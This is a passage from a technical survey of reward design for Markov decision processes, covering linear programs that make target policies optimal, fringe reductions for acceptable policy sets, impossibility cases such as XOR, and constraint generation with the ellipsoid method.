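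*How Does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) calls the feasible reward set "unstable" because changing the expert's action in one state can shrink the set from a continuum of rewards to a single one, or do the reverse. When the target policy comes from observing an expert, its action in an unvisited state may not be well defined, since nobody has seen the expert there. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) similarly notes that earlier definitions of the feasible set, including the one by Metelli and colleagues, are more restrictive because they need the expert's policy in every state. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) applies the older definition to recorded behaviour and examines a subset of the feasible rewards as a possible target for learning. If the recordings miss at least one state at every step, all the rewards in that subset have a trivial form that doesn't depend on the transition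 probabilities.

### Accepting every completion

The designer usually wants the agent to act like the target in the states the target visits, and doesn't care what it does elsewhere. A completion of the target is any policy that matches it in the states it visits. The completions of aa are aa and ab.

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* requires every policy whose start value is within ε of the best to agree with the target in the states the target visits. All completions have the same occupancy vector as the target, so by the earlier rule they tie with it. Any policy that departs from the target in one of those visited states has a different vector, so a positive margin is possible again.

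Listing the comparisons brings the exponential growth back, however. Even if a rival departs from the target in only one visited state, it can choose any actions in the unvisited ones. If the target visits k states, there are

> k × (|A| − 1) × |A|^(|S|−k)

rivals of this kind. For aa the formula gives 2, namely ba and bb, and the comparison with bb is the one the neighbour test missed. With 100 states, 4 actions and a target that visits 10 states, it gives about 4.6 × 10⁵⁵.

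*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), which studies attackers who alter the rewards a learning agent receives, also requires strict optimality only on the states and actions that the target policy uses. The paper extends its test to a set of target policies by choosing the one with the largest margin. This choice can determine whether an attack is possible, because constraints in a state that one policy never visits may make another policy in the set unenforceable while the first remains enforceable.

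### Value variables for the unvisited states

The value variables from the previous section can replace the list of completions. In visited states, V must equal the value of the target's action. In unvisited states, V only has to be an upper limit:

> V(s) = R(s, target's action) + γ × (expected V of the next state) if the target visits s,
>
> V(s) ≥ R(s,a) + γ × (expected V of the next state) for every pair (s,a).

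The equation covers only visited states, so the target policy's actions in unvisited states do not appear in the linear program. In a visited state, the target policy's action leads only to visited states, so the equation still determines V at every visited state without involving the unvisited ones.

For the policy aa and the reward that gives 10 for action b in y, the equation V(x) = 1 + V(x)/2 gives V(x) = 2. Action b in y requires V(y) ≥ 10 + V(y)/2, so V(y) ≥ 20. Action b in x then requires V(x) ≥ 0 + V(y)/2 ≥ 10, which contradicts V(x) = 2, so the program rejects the reward. For the reward that gives 1 for staying put, V(x) is also 2, but any V(y) from 2 to 4 satisfies the constraints, so the program accepts it.

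To see how one unknown covers both completions, leave the rewards as symbols. The equation gives V(x) = 2R(x,a), and the inequalities for y become

> V(y) ≥ 2R(y,b) and V(y) ≥ R(y,a) + R(x,a).

The remaining inequality, for b in x, is 2R(x,a) ≥ R(x,b) + V(y)/2. It is easiest to satisfy when V(y) is as small as possible, so that it equals the larger of its two lower limits. If the larger limit is 2R(y,b), the inequality becomes 2R(x,a) ≥ R(x,b) + R(y,b), which is the comparison with bb. If it is R(y,a) + R(x,a), collecting the R(x,a) terms and multiplying by 4/3 gives the comparison with ba. V(y) stands for the best that any rival policy could do after reaching y, so the program doesn't have to list every such policy. With 90 unvisited states and 4 actions, the program uses 90 unknowns and 360 inequalities instead of listing 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ completions.

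### Adding a margin

These conditions allow ties with rivals that leave the target's path. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* adds the margin and looks for the smallest change to an existing reward. (The paper's main problem, in which the designer may choose among many acceptable policies, is NP-hard.) With Q(s,a) as an unknown for each action value, the program for one target is:

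> Choose R, Q and V to minimise the distance between R and the existing reward, subject to
>
> Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_(s′) P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every pair (s,a),
>
> Q(s, target's action) ≥ Q(s,a) + l(s,a) for every visited s and every other action a,
>
> V(s) = Q(s, target's action) for every visited s,
>
> V(s) ≥ Q(s,a) for every unvisited s and every action a.

The designer computes the required gaps, l(s,a), beforehand. All the constraints are linear, and the paper measures distance by the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the problem is a convex quadratic program.

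The solver may return a V that is too high in unvisited states, so its Q and V need not be the values of any policy. This does no harm, because the paper proves that if some Q and V satisfy the constraints for a reward R, then the true optimal values under R also satisfy them. The proof starts from the solver's Q and V and repeatedly replaces each V(s) with the largest Q(s,a), then recomputes Q. This is value iteration, which converges to the optimal values from any starting point.

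1. In a visited state, V doesn't change. The target's action already has the largest Q, and V already equals it.
2. The Q of the target's action in a visited state doesn't change either, because that action leads only to visited states.
3. In an unvisited state, V was at least as large as every Q, so it can only fall or stay the same.
4. The Q of every other action can therefore only fall or stay the same, and no required gap becomes narrower.

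The constraints hold after every round, and they also hold in the limit because none of them is a strict inequality. For example, suppose the solver returned V(y) = 4 with the reward for staying put. Successive rounds lower V(y) to 3, 2.5 and 2.25, approaching the true value of 2. V(x) stays at 2, and the gap between a and b in x grows from 0 towards 1. The target's advantage computed from the solver's values can therefore be smaller than its true advantage, but never larger.

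### How large the gaps have to be

As before, a gap in one state becomes a lead in start value when multiplied by the rival's visits to that state. For a visited state s and a wrong action a, consider all policies that take a in s, follow the target in its other visited states and do anything in the unvisited ones. The paper sets

> l(s,a) = ε / (the smallest number of discounted visits to s by any of these policies).

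As with neighbours, the denominator is never 0. The minimum is over exponentially many policies, but we can find it by solving an ordinary planning problem. We fix the actions in the visited states, give a reward of −1 for each visit to s, and maximise the total discounted reward. For aa, the policies that take b in x are ba and bb, which visit x with weights 4/3 and 1. The minimum is 1, so l(x,b) = ε.

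With these gaps, the target policy beats each such policy by at least ε, because its lead is at least the visits times the gap. We can handle a policy that differs from the target in several visited states as in the neighbour lemma, by switching it back to the target's actions one visited state at a time without lowering its start value.

However, the program can require a larger change to the reward than necessary. Suppose the existing reward is 1 for (x,b) and (y,a) and 0 for the other pairs, so that ba earns 2, and the designer wants staying in x to earn at least 1 more than any policy that leaves x. The smallest total change that achieves this raises R(x,a) from 0 to 3/2. Staying in x then earns 3, which is exactly 1 more than ba earns. The gap between a and b in x is only 3/4, which is enough for ba because ba visits x with weight 4/3, but the program requires a gap of 1 to cover bb.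 It therefore raises R(x,a) to 5/3, which is 1/6 more than necessary and gives a lead of 4/3 over ba.

In general, the program increases the size of the reward change by at most the size of l, measured in the same norm. To prove this, take the reward that meets the original requirement with the smallest change, and subtract l(s,a) from the reward of each wrong action in a visited state. The target's rewards stay the same and every gap widens by at least l(s,a), so the result satisfies the program. The solver's answer can't require a larger change than this one. The paper states the bound for the Euclidean norm, but the argument works for any norm.

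In the example, the bound is 1, six times the actual extra cost. It is loose because the proof adds the full gaps to a reward that already has a margin. The bound can also be large in absolute terms, since a state that some rival policy visits with a discounted weight of only 0.01 needs a gap of 100ε. Much of that gap may be unavoidable, because a rival that rarely visits the state must lose a lot of reward on each visit to fall behind by ε.

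A larger program removes the extra cost altogether. Any policy that departs from the target takes some wrong action a in some visited state s. For each such pair, treat a as the only action available in s and give this restricted environment its own set of value variables U, with U(s′) an upper limit on what an agent can earn from s′. Requiring

> U(start) ≤ target's start value − ε

then says exactly that no policy taking a in s comes within less than ε of the target. In the example with R(x,a) = 3/2, U(x) = U(y) = 2 meets these conditions, so this version accepts the cheaper reward. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 visited states there are 30 such pairs, which means 3,000 value variables and about 12,000 inequalities. That is about 30 times the size of the program with a single V, but still polynomial in the number of states.

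## Several acceptable policies at once

A target policy and its completions form an acceptable set, and a designer may also accept several policies for other reasons, such as when two routes to a goal are equally good. Testing the neighbours of one policy is then not enough, because some of them may be acceptable and the other acceptable policies have neighbours too. Abel and colleagues compare the acceptable set G with its fringe, the policies outside G that are neighbours of at least one policy in G. This reduction is exact in every finite environment, although the printed proof has two gaps and the printed bound on the fringe's size is too low.

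### The algorithm

Algorithm 1 in their paper takes an environment and a list of the policies in G.

1. List the fringe. Change one action in one state of an acceptable policy, do this in every possible way for every acceptable policy, and discard duplicates and any results that are in G.
2. Compute the occupancy vectors of all policies in G and in the fringe.
3. Pick one acceptable policy as a reference and require every other acceptable policy to have the same start value. This takes |G| − 1 equations.
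4. Require the start value of every fringe policy to be at least ε below that of the reference.
5. Find the reward that maximises ε under these constraints.
6. If ε is positive, return the reward. Otherwise return "none".

Step 5 needs the reward bounds that the pseudocode omits, so the program below adds −1 ≤ R(s,a) ≤ 1.

Take the two-state environment in which every action fails a quarter of the time, and accept aa and ab. The designer wants a in x and has no preference in y. Every policy visits y here, so the reward has to create the tie. The occupancy vectors computed earlier give the equation

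> (7/4)R(x,a) + (1/4)R(y,a) = (5/3)R(x,a) + (1/3)R(y,b),

which simplifies to R(x,a) + 3R(y,a) = 4R(y,b). The fringe consists of ba and bb. The best margin is 25/8, with rewards of 1 for (x,a), −1 for (x,b), −1 for (y,a) and −1/2 for (y,b). Both acceptable policies then earn 3/2, while ba earns −2 and bb earns −13/8. The reward for a in y is lower than the reward for b because a returns the agent to x more often, and x is worth more. Giving 1 to every acceptable pair and −1 to (x,b) also makes aa and ab tie, but with a margin of only 5/2.

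### The size of the fringe

A policy has |S| × (|A| − 1) neighbours, so the fringe contains at most |S|(|A| − 1)|G| policies. Abel and colleagues give the bound as |A||G|, which is wrong even for a single policy. With 4 states and 3 actions, their bound allows 3 fringe policies, but there are 4 × 2 = 8 neighbours. The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion that the program's size is polynomial in |S|, |A| and |G|.

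Acceptable policies can share neighbours, which makes the fringe smaller. In this environment, two acceptable policies have 13 fringe policies if they differ in one state, 14 if they differ in two, and 16 if they differ in three or four, compared with 79 policies in the full list.

The saving disappears if G is exponentially large and has no convenient structure. Suppose each state has two actions, a and b, and the designer accepts every policy that uses b in an even number of states. Half of all policies are then acceptable. Changing any one action in an acceptable policy makes the number of states that use b odd, so the fringe consists of the other half of all policies.

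### Letting acceptable policies differ in value

Requiring every acceptable policy to be optimal is a strict condition. Abel and colleagues call this the equal variant. They also define a range variant, in which acceptable policies may have different start values as long as each value is higher than that of every unacceptable policy.

Without a common value, the direct program compares every acceptable policy with every fringe policy. A threshold variable c avoids this:

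> ρ^g · R ≥ c + ε for every acceptable policy g,
>
> ρ^f · R ≤ c for every fringe policy f.

Subtracting the second line from the first recovers every comparison. Conversely, if all the comparisons hold, setting c to the highest start value in the fringe satisfies both lines. Adding the unknown c therefore reduces the number of inequalities from |G| × |fringe| to |G| + |fringe|. With 100 states, 4 actions and 50 acceptable policies that share no neighbours, the fringe has 15,000 policies, and the number of inequalities falls from 750,000 to 15,050.

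### Why the fringe is enough

The claim is that if, under some reward, every acceptable policy beats every fringe policy by at least some ε > 0, then every acceptable policy also beats every unacceptable policy by at least ε. This covers both variants.

Abel and colleagues argue that a sequence of one-state improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to an optimal policy in G. The sequence must pass through the fringe before it reaches G, so some fringe policy is better than the starting policy, and every acceptable policy is better than that fringe policy.

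The printed argument assumes that each step raises the value from the start state, but the switch from aa to ab in the previous section did not. Policy improvement guarantees only that the new policy's value is at least as high from every state and higher from at least one, which need not be the start state. *Improved bound on the worst case complexity of Policy Iteration* (Hollanders, Gerencsér and colleagues, 2014) calls this strict domination.

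The argument also assumes there is only one optimal policy. Suppose the reward is constant and only aa is acceptable. Every policy is then optimal, so no sequence of improving steps leads from bb to aa. The fringe constraints do reject this reward, but the printed proof doesn't show why such ties always appear in the fringe.

Two facts repair the proof.

If a policy is not optimal from every state, there is a state where switching its action produces a policy that strictly dominates it. A sequence of such switches ends at a policy that is optimal from every state. Each switch either raises the start value or leaves it unchanged.

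**Policies that are optimal from every state are connected by changes to one state's action at a time.** Let V\*(s) be the highest value any policy achieves from s, and Q\*(s,a) the value of taking a once in s and acting optimally afterwards. An action is optimal in s if Q\*(s,a) = V\*(s). Lee (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point*, proves that a deterministic policy is optimal from every state exactly when it uses an optimal action in every state. If a policy uses only optimal actions, V\* satisfies the equations that define the policy's state values. Those equations have only one solution, so the policy's values are V\*. Conversely, if a policy's values are V\*, each of its actions must be optimal. Any choice of one optimal action per state therefore gives an optimal policy, so we can turn one optimal policy into another by changing one state at a time, and every policy in between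 is also optimal.

The proof now goes as follows.

1. Start from an acceptable policy and follow a sequence of one-state improvements. Suppose it leaves G. The first policy outside G is a neighbour of the acceptable policy just before it, so it belongs to the fringe, and its start value is at least as high. But the constraints put every fringe policy at least ε below every acceptable one. The sequence therefore stays in G and ends at an acceptable policy g\* that is optimal from every state.
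2. Take any policy π outside G. One-state improvements lead from π to some policy that is optimal from every state, and one-state switches lead from there to g\*. The start value never falls along this combined path.
3. The path begins outside G and ends inside it. The last policy before it first enters G belongs to the fringe, and its start value is at least that of π. Every acceptable policy beats this fringe policy by at least ε, so it beats π by at least ε.

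The full list also includes the fringe constraints, so they exclude no valid reward. The short and full programs therefore have the same solutions with positive ε and the same best margin when it is positive, and they return "none" in the same cases. The proof holds even if policies do not visit every state, provided the program keeps the inequalities that reduce to 0 ≥ ε.

Abel and colleagues also observe that one-state switches must connect any two acceptable policies without leaving G. This follows from the repaired argument. One-state switches lead from each acceptable policy to an optimal one without leaving G. Switches between optimal policies also stay in G, because leaving it would require passing through a fringe policy with the optimal value. A set of two policies that differ in several states therefore fails immediately.

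### The XOR task

The simplest set that fails is {ab, ba}. Abel and colleagues compare it to XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, because an acceptable policy must use b in exactly one of the two states. Consider again the environment where the agent alternates between x and y whatever it does:

| Policy | (x,a) | (x,b) | (y,a) | (y,b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
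| ab (acceptable) | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| ba (acceptable) | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| aa | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The first two rows have the same sum as the last two. As shown earlier, if ab and ba are both optimal, aa and bb must therefore tie with them, so ε cannot be positive. The threshold version fails for the same reason, since it requires the acceptable policies to earn at least 2c + 2ε together and the others at most 2c, but the two totals must be equal.

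Changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor does not help, as Abel and colleagues note. Occupancy vectors here have four entries and satisfy two flow equations, so they lie in a plane. If all four vectors are different, they are the corners of a quadrilateral whose sides join neighbours, so ab and ba are at opposite corners. A reward and a threshold define a straight line across the plane, and no straight line can separate two opposite corners from the other two. If the vectors are not all different, some policy never visits y, so an acceptable policy ties with an unacceptable one.

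A set of acceptable policies must be connected by one-state switches for a suitable reward to exist, but being connected does not guarantee one. Suppose an environment has three states and actions do not affect transitions. The set {aaa, aab, abb, bbb} is connected, but the XOR argument rules it out too because the vectors of aaa and bbb have the same sum as those of aba and bab. The sums match because, in every state, one policy in each pair uses a and the other uses b.

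### Sets made from a choice of actions in each state

When every policy visits every state, a simple test for the equal variant is whether the acceptable policies form a product set, meaning one that allows certain actions in each state independently of the choices in other states. A policy that is optimal from the start must use an optimal action in every state, because a suboptimal action in a visited state would lower its start value. By Lee's result, the policies that tie for the best start value are all the combinations of optimal actions, so they form a product set.

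So G has to be a product. Every product also works, since a reward of 1 for each allowed action and 0 for the rest makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. For example, {aa, ab} is a product because it allows a in x and either action in y, but {ab, ba} is not, because the smallest product that contains both policies contains all four. Abel and colleagues give the task "always move in the same direction" in a grid, which accepts four policies, one for each direction. If movement is random enough for every policy to visit every cell, a reward that makes all four optimal also makes every action optimal in every cell, so every policy ties.

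The occupancy polytope reflects the same rule. The two corners joined by an edge are the only optimal deterministic policies under some reward. These two policies form a product set, so they differ in exactly one state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* proves this for long-run average costs and shows that a corner has at most |S|(|A| − 1) Pareto-optimal neighbours, the same as the neighbour count above. (A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on one.) *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) uses a similar result for discounted rewards when the agent may start in any state. Its method solves one ordinary planning problem, then finds the remaining Pareto-optimal corners by moving from neighbour to neighbour. The paper's one-state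 rule holds for almost all transition probabilities and rewards.

A designer can describe a product by listing the allowed actions, and does not need to list its policies. Value variables turn this description into a program:

> V(s) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_(s′) P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every allowed pair (s,a),
>
> m(s,a) × [V(s) − R(s,a) − γ Σ_(s′) P(s′|s,a) V(s′)] ≥ ε for every other pair (s,a).

Here m(s,a) is the smallest number of discounted visits to s by any policy that takes action a in state s and allowed actions everywhere else. As in the previous section, the designer can compute it beforehand by solving one planning problem for each forbidden pair (s,a).

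The equations make all the acceptable policies tie. A fringe policy uses exactly one forbidden action, so it loses the bracketed amount once per discounted visit to the state where it takes that action. Multiplying this amount by the smallest discounted number of visits gives the smallest loss among the fringe policies that use that action. The inequalities therefore express the fringe constraints exactly, and the program finds the same best margin as Algorithm 1. In the example with aa and ab, the forbidden pair is (x,b). Policies ba and bb visit x with weights 7/5 and 5/4, so m(x,b) = 5/4. Under the reward found earlier, the bracket equals 5/2, so the smallest loss is 25/8.

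The program has one constraint for each state-action pair, plus the reward bounds. With 100 states, 4 actions and 2 allowed actions in each state, it has 200 equations and 200 inequalities. The acceptable set contains 2¹⁰⁰ policies, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many to list as input to Algorithm 1.

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* also describes acceptable policies by listing actions, but it requires only that every policy within ε of the best be acceptable, so an acceptable policy may still do badly. The table compares the requirements in the environment where the agent alternates between x and y.

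| Acceptable set | All tie for best | All beat the rest | Every near-optimal policy is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa, ab | possible | possible | possible |
| aa, ab, ba | impossible | possible | possible |
| ab, ba | impossible | impossible | possible |

The requirement in the last column is always easy to meet here by making one acceptable policy the only near-optimal one. Changing an existing reward as little as possible is harder, because the designer must decide which acceptable policies to favour. There can be exponentially many candidates, and the general problem is NP-hard. Requiring all acceptable policies to tie removes this choice and leaves a convex problem. The choice is also easy when actions do not affect transitions. The paper proves that the smallest change then comes from favouring, in each state, the allowed action with the highest existing reward.

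### Separating acceptable from unacceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that, in the range variant, a reward and a threshold that separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exist exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups' occupancy vectors do not intersect. In the XOR task, the midpoint between ab and ba is also the midpoint between aa and bb, so the hulls intersect.

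The equal variant needs a stricter condition. A reward that gives all acceptable policies the same start value also gives that value to any combination of their vectors whose weights add up to 1, even if some weights are negative. By Farkas's lemma, a suitable reward exists exactly when no such combination lies in the convex hull of the unacceptable policies. This explains the middle row of the table. In that environment,

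> vector of bb = vector of ab + vector of ba − vector of aa.

The value of bb is a weighted sum of the values of the other three policies, with weights of 1 for ab, 1 for ba and −1 for aa. If aa, ab and ba tie, then bb must tie with them. But the negative weight means that bb is not an ordinary average of the other three, so the range variant can exclude it. A reward of 1 for a and −1 for b gives start values of 2 for aa, 2/3 for ab, −2/3 for ba and −2 for bb, which leaves a margin of 4/3 between ba and bb.

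Duality also gives the largest possible margin. With rewards between −1 and 1, one vector can lead another by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The best margin in the range variant is the smallest such distance between the two convex hulls. In this example, the closest acceptable point to bb is ba. Their vectors differ by 2/3 in each of two entries, so the best margin is again 4/3.

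Miura's setting is broader than that of Abel and colleagues because the designer lists the unacceptable policies explicitly, and some policies may be on neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable list. The fringe argument doesn't apply there, since a path of improvements could pass through unclassified policies. The threshold program still works with one inequality for each listed policy.

When the hulls meet, Miura allows several reward functions, each with its own threshold, and accepts a policy if it reaches all the thresholds. In the XOR example, reward 1 for using b gives 0 to aa, 2/3 to ab, 4/3 to ba and 2 to bb. A threshold of 1/3 on this reward excludes aa. The opposite reward, −1 for using b, with a threshold of −5/3, excludes bb. Miura proves that this method can separate any two lists of deterministic policies, as long as no policy on one list has the same occupancy vector as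 a policy on the other. Each unacceptable vector is a corner of the polytope, so it is never an average of acceptable ones, and one reward can exclude it. In the worst case, the method needs one reward for every unacceptable policy. The agent also has to satisfy constraints instead of maximising a single sum.

### How many sets a reward can express

Abel and colleagues estimated how often a suitable reward exists by running their algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, with 200 sets per data point. By default, the environment had 4 states, 3 actions, γ = 0.95 and fixed, randomly chosen transition probabilities, and each set contained two policies. In separate tests, they varied the number of states, the number of actions, γ, the size of the set, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. They controlled how much the policies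 differed by starting with one policy and creating the others from it, tossing a weighted coin in each state to decide whether to replace its action with a random one.

In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward. The fraction of sets with one fell as the sets grew and as their policies differed more from each other. The range variant succeeded clearly more often than the equal variant. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

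Much of this follows from counting policies. The 81 policies form 3,240 pairs, of which only 81 × 8 / 2 = 324 are neighbours. Since an expressible set must be connected, at most 10% of random pairs can succeed in either variant, whatever the transitions. If every policy visits every state and the reward may depend on the action, each pair of neighbours is a product, so both variants succeed on exactly these pairs. The variants can then differ only for larger sets or more restricted rewards.

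Under the same conditions, 108 of the 85,320 possible sets of three policies are products, which allow all three actions in one state and a single action in each of the others. Another 1,944 consist of one policy and two of its neighbours that differ from it in different states. The range variant can separate these by giving the two neighbours a small, equal disadvantage and all other neighbours a large one. It therefore succeeds on about 2.4% of the sets, while the equal variant succeeds on 0.13%.

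Random sets are a harsh test, since a designer's acceptable policies usually have something in common. Abel and colleagues also applied the algorithm to a chosen set of two policies in the textbook grid, where each move had a 35% chance of going sideways. Both policies were very cautious near the fire, moving at right angles to it and relying on slips to make progress. A Q-learning agent quickly learned one of them from the constructed reward. When the agent was trained on the usual reward of 1 at the goal and −1 in the fire, its final policy matched the acceptable policies slightly less well, averaged over 50 runs. The usual reward favours different behaviour, so this comparison mainly confirms that the constructed reward expresses the chosen task. It provides little evidence on whether such rewards speed up learning in general.

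### Orders of policies and trajectories

A designer may want to rank policies instead of dividing them into two groups. Abel and colleagues allow any partial order, so the designer can rank one policy above another, rank two as equally good, and leave other pairs unranked. This needs no fringe because each stated comparison becomes one inequality or equation, which makes the program about as long as the designer's list. Ranking all |A|^|S| policies makes both the list and the program exponentially large in the number of states. An acceptable set, by contrast, is a short description that implies comparisons with every policy outside it.

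The designer can still avoid redundant comparisons. For a strict ranking of 81 policies, 80 inequalities between consecutive policies imply all 3,240 pairwise comparisons. But a partial order does not constrain the policies it leaves out, so its highest-ranked policy may not be optimal. To ensure that it is, the designer has to add the one-action test for that policy.

The same approach works for trajectories, which are fixed sequences of states and actions. A designer might prefer trajectories that reach a goal safely within thirty steps, for example. The discounted return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of rewards, with weight γ^t on the pair at step t, so the program needs no transition probabilities or occupancy vectors. It requires each preferred trajectory to earn at least ε more than the one it should beat. (The printed inequality has "at most ε", which would let the solver raise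 ε without limit.)

Some orders have no suitable reward either. Suppose the agent always moves from x to y, and the designer prefers the two-step trajectories that use a and then b, or b and then a, to those that repeat an action. With γ = 1/2, the two preferred trajectories together earn R(x,a) + R(x,b) + (1/2)R(y,a) + (1/2)R(y,b). The other two earn the same total, so no reward can make each preferred trajectory earn more than each of the others.

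## Adding comparisons only when they are violated

The reductions so far replace the exponential list of comparisons before the solver starts. Constraint generation keeps the list but adds a comparison to the linear program only after a candidate reward has violated it. It relies on a planner, which is any algorithm that finds a best policy for a known reward, such as policy iteration or a route finder on a map.

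### The loop

1. Put at least one rival on a list. (With an empty list, ε could grow without limit.)
2. Solve the basic program with the listed rivals only. This gives a reward R and a margin ε.
3. Find the rival with the highest start value under R.
4. If the target beats this rival by less than ε, add the rival to the list and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop and return R.

Steps 3 and 4 need a separation oracle, a procedure that either confirms a proposed solution or returns an inequality that it violates.

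When the loop stops, R and ε solve the full program exactly. They satisfy every comparison, and no other reward can achieve a wider margin, because adding the unlisted comparisons can't raise the best margin above ε.

In every round, ε is an upper bound on the best margin, and the target's smallest lead under the current R is a lower bound. A designer can therefore stop early once the two are close enough. If ε falls to 0, no allowed reward works, and the loop can also stop.

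### What the oracle has to check

The oracle first runs the planner under R. If the planner finds a policy with a higher start value than the target, that policy violates its comparison because ε is never negative, so it goes on the list.

If the target is already optimal, the planner may return the target itself, which doesn't show whether it beats the runner-up by the required ε. When the target visits every state, the runner-up is a neighbour or ties with one, by the neighbour lemma. So the oracle computes the start values of the |S| × (|A| − 1) neighbours and picks the neighbour with the highest value.

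When the target policy never visits some states, the planner can find better policies that the neighbour test misses. In the earlier example, with target aa and a reward of 10 for staying in y, the planner immediately returns bb, although neither neighbour beats the target.

If such a target is already optimal, the oracle has to find the best policy that departs from it in a visited state. It can do this by planning once for each wrong action in each visited state, with the agent forced to take that action there. The best policy from these runs is the closest rival.

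Ratliff and colleagues use a margin that sets a loss l for each state-action pair. Finding the most violated comparison then takes only one planning run, with the reward R + l.

The guarantee depends on the planner. If the planner fails to find a better policy that exists, the loop can stop with a reward under which the target isn't optimal. If the planner's policy is always within δ of the best, the target is also within δ of the best when the planner finds nothing better.

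### A worked run

Take the two-state example without failures and let bb be the target. The list starts with ab, so the first program maximises ε subject to

> R(x,b) + R(y,b) − 2R(x,a) ≥ ε.

The best margin is 4, with R(x,b) = R(y,b) = 1 and R(x,a) = −1. The solver can give R(y,a) any allowed value, because neither policy uses that pair. Policy bb earns 2 and is optimal for every such value, although ba ties with it if R(y,a) = 1. In the neighbour check, bb leads ba by (2/3)(1 − R(y,a)), which is at most 4/3. This is less than the margin of 4, so ba is added to the list.

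The second program is the short program solved earlier for bb. Its best margin is 2, with a reward of 1 for (y,b) and −1 for everything else. The target now leads every rival by 2, so the loop stops.

| Round | Rivals on the list | ε | Lead over ab | Lead over ba | Lead over aa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab | 4 | 4 | 0 to 4/3 | 4 |
| 2 | ab, ba | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The loop never adds aa here because aa has the same occupancy vector as ab. It also leaves out aa when actions fail a quarter of the time, even though all four vectors then differ. In that case, the loop again starts from ab, and adding ba lowers the margin from 10/3 to 10/7. The target then leads aa by 44/21, more than the required 10/7.

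Starting from ba in the version without failures can produce the other kind of cut. The first program again has a best margin of 2, but it leaves R(x,a) free. If the solver chooses R(x,a) = 1, staying in x earns 2 while bb earns 0. The planner then returns ab, and the second program gives the same final reward as before.

### Why the loop ends, and how long it can take

Each new solution satisfies all the listed comparisons, so the loop never adds the same rival policy twice. Since there are |A|^|S| − 1 rival policies, the loop must end.

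This proof shows only that the number of rounds is at most exponential. The solution in step 2 usually lies at a corner of the region that the listed inequalities allow, and a new inequality may remove only a small part of the region around that corner. The next solution can be almost as bad as the last one. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues point out that a similar loop for two-player games, which repeatedly adds a best response to the current strategies, may need exponentially many rounds as the game grows.

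If the target visits every state, the designer can avoid the exponential limit by adding only neighbours. Any solution that violates a comparison also violates one with a neighbour, so the loop adds at most |S| × (|A| − 1) rivals. But the designer could then put all the neighbours in the program from the start.

### The ellipsoid method

A different choice of test points removes the exponential limit for any target. The ellipsoid method, which Khachiyan used in 1979 to give the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, tests the centre of a region instead of a corner:

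1. Start with a ball that contains every allowed solution.
2. Give its centre to the separation oracle.
3. If the centre violates an inequality, discard the half of the region that the inequality rules out. If the centre satisfies them all, discard the half where the objective is lower.
4. Enclose the remaining half in a new ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and repeat from its centre.

Each cut passes through the centre, so every round shrinks the volume by at least a fixed factor, which depends on the number of unknowns but not on the number of inequalities. Grotschel, Lovasz and Schrijver (1981), in *The Ellipsoid Method and Its Consequences in Combinatorial Optimization*, used this to prove that a polynomial-time oracle is enough to solve a problem in polynomial time, even if its list of inequalities is exponentially long. Planning, the neighbour checks and the restricted planning runs all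 take polynomial time, so the basic program meets this condition.

The theorem also requires the designer to know a small ball inside the allowed region. Grotschel and colleagues show that this requirement matters, because without such a ball an adversary could keep changing a very thin region while staying consistent with all the oracle's previous answers. For reward construction, a ball is easy to find if the program allows ε to go down to −1. The point with all rewards at 0 and ε = −1/2 satisfies every comparison with 1/2 to spare, and every point within (1 − γ)/8 of it also satisfies every comparison. If several acceptable policies must tie, the equations that express the ties make the region flat, so the designer has to use those equations to eliminate unknowns first.

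An exact answer also requires every inequality to be short enough to write down. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) checks this condition for another program with exponentially many constraints. The condition holds for the reward program because each occupancy vector solves |S| linear equations, so its entries are fractions with a manageable number of digits.

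The same argument applies to other exponentially long lists of constraints. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) studies a program whose constraints cover every ordering of N elements in each state. With N = 10, each state has 3,628,800 orderings, but the oracle can check a proposed solution by sorting.

*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses a planner as the oracle for a set of rewards. The set contains every reward under which an expert's policy is within ε of the best, and the goal is a policy that does well under the worst of them. To test a reward, the oracle runs the planner once. If the resulting policy beats the expert by more than ε, the oracle returns that comparison, and otherwise it accepts the reward. The oracle needs no neighbour check, because ε is a tolerance here and not a required lead.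 Experts from several environments can share one reward, with a separate oracle for each environment.

The ellipsoid method is slow in practice. With n unknowns, the version that Grotschel and colleagues analyse runs for 4n² rounds times a logarithm that depends on the accuracy and the sizes of the two balls, and each round requires at least one planning run. The two-state example has five unknowns, so this is 100 rounds times the logarithm, whereas the simple loop took two. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 401 unknowns, and 4n² is 643,204. *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2011) also gives a limit of order n² times a logarithm, with additional work of order n² in each round.

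Grotschel and colleagues saw the method as a way to prove that fast algorithms exist and to suggest where to look for practical ones. They did not expect it to compete with specialised algorithms. The lecture notes *IE418*, on integer programming, call the method computationally impractical but its theoretical consequences enormous. Huang and colleagues reached a similar judgment about their own algorithm, which runs one ellipsoid method inside another. For their experiments they used an approximate algorithm whose error shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. In one test, the expert moved on a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid with a fifth, unknown type. The resulting policy avoided the unknown terrain completely.

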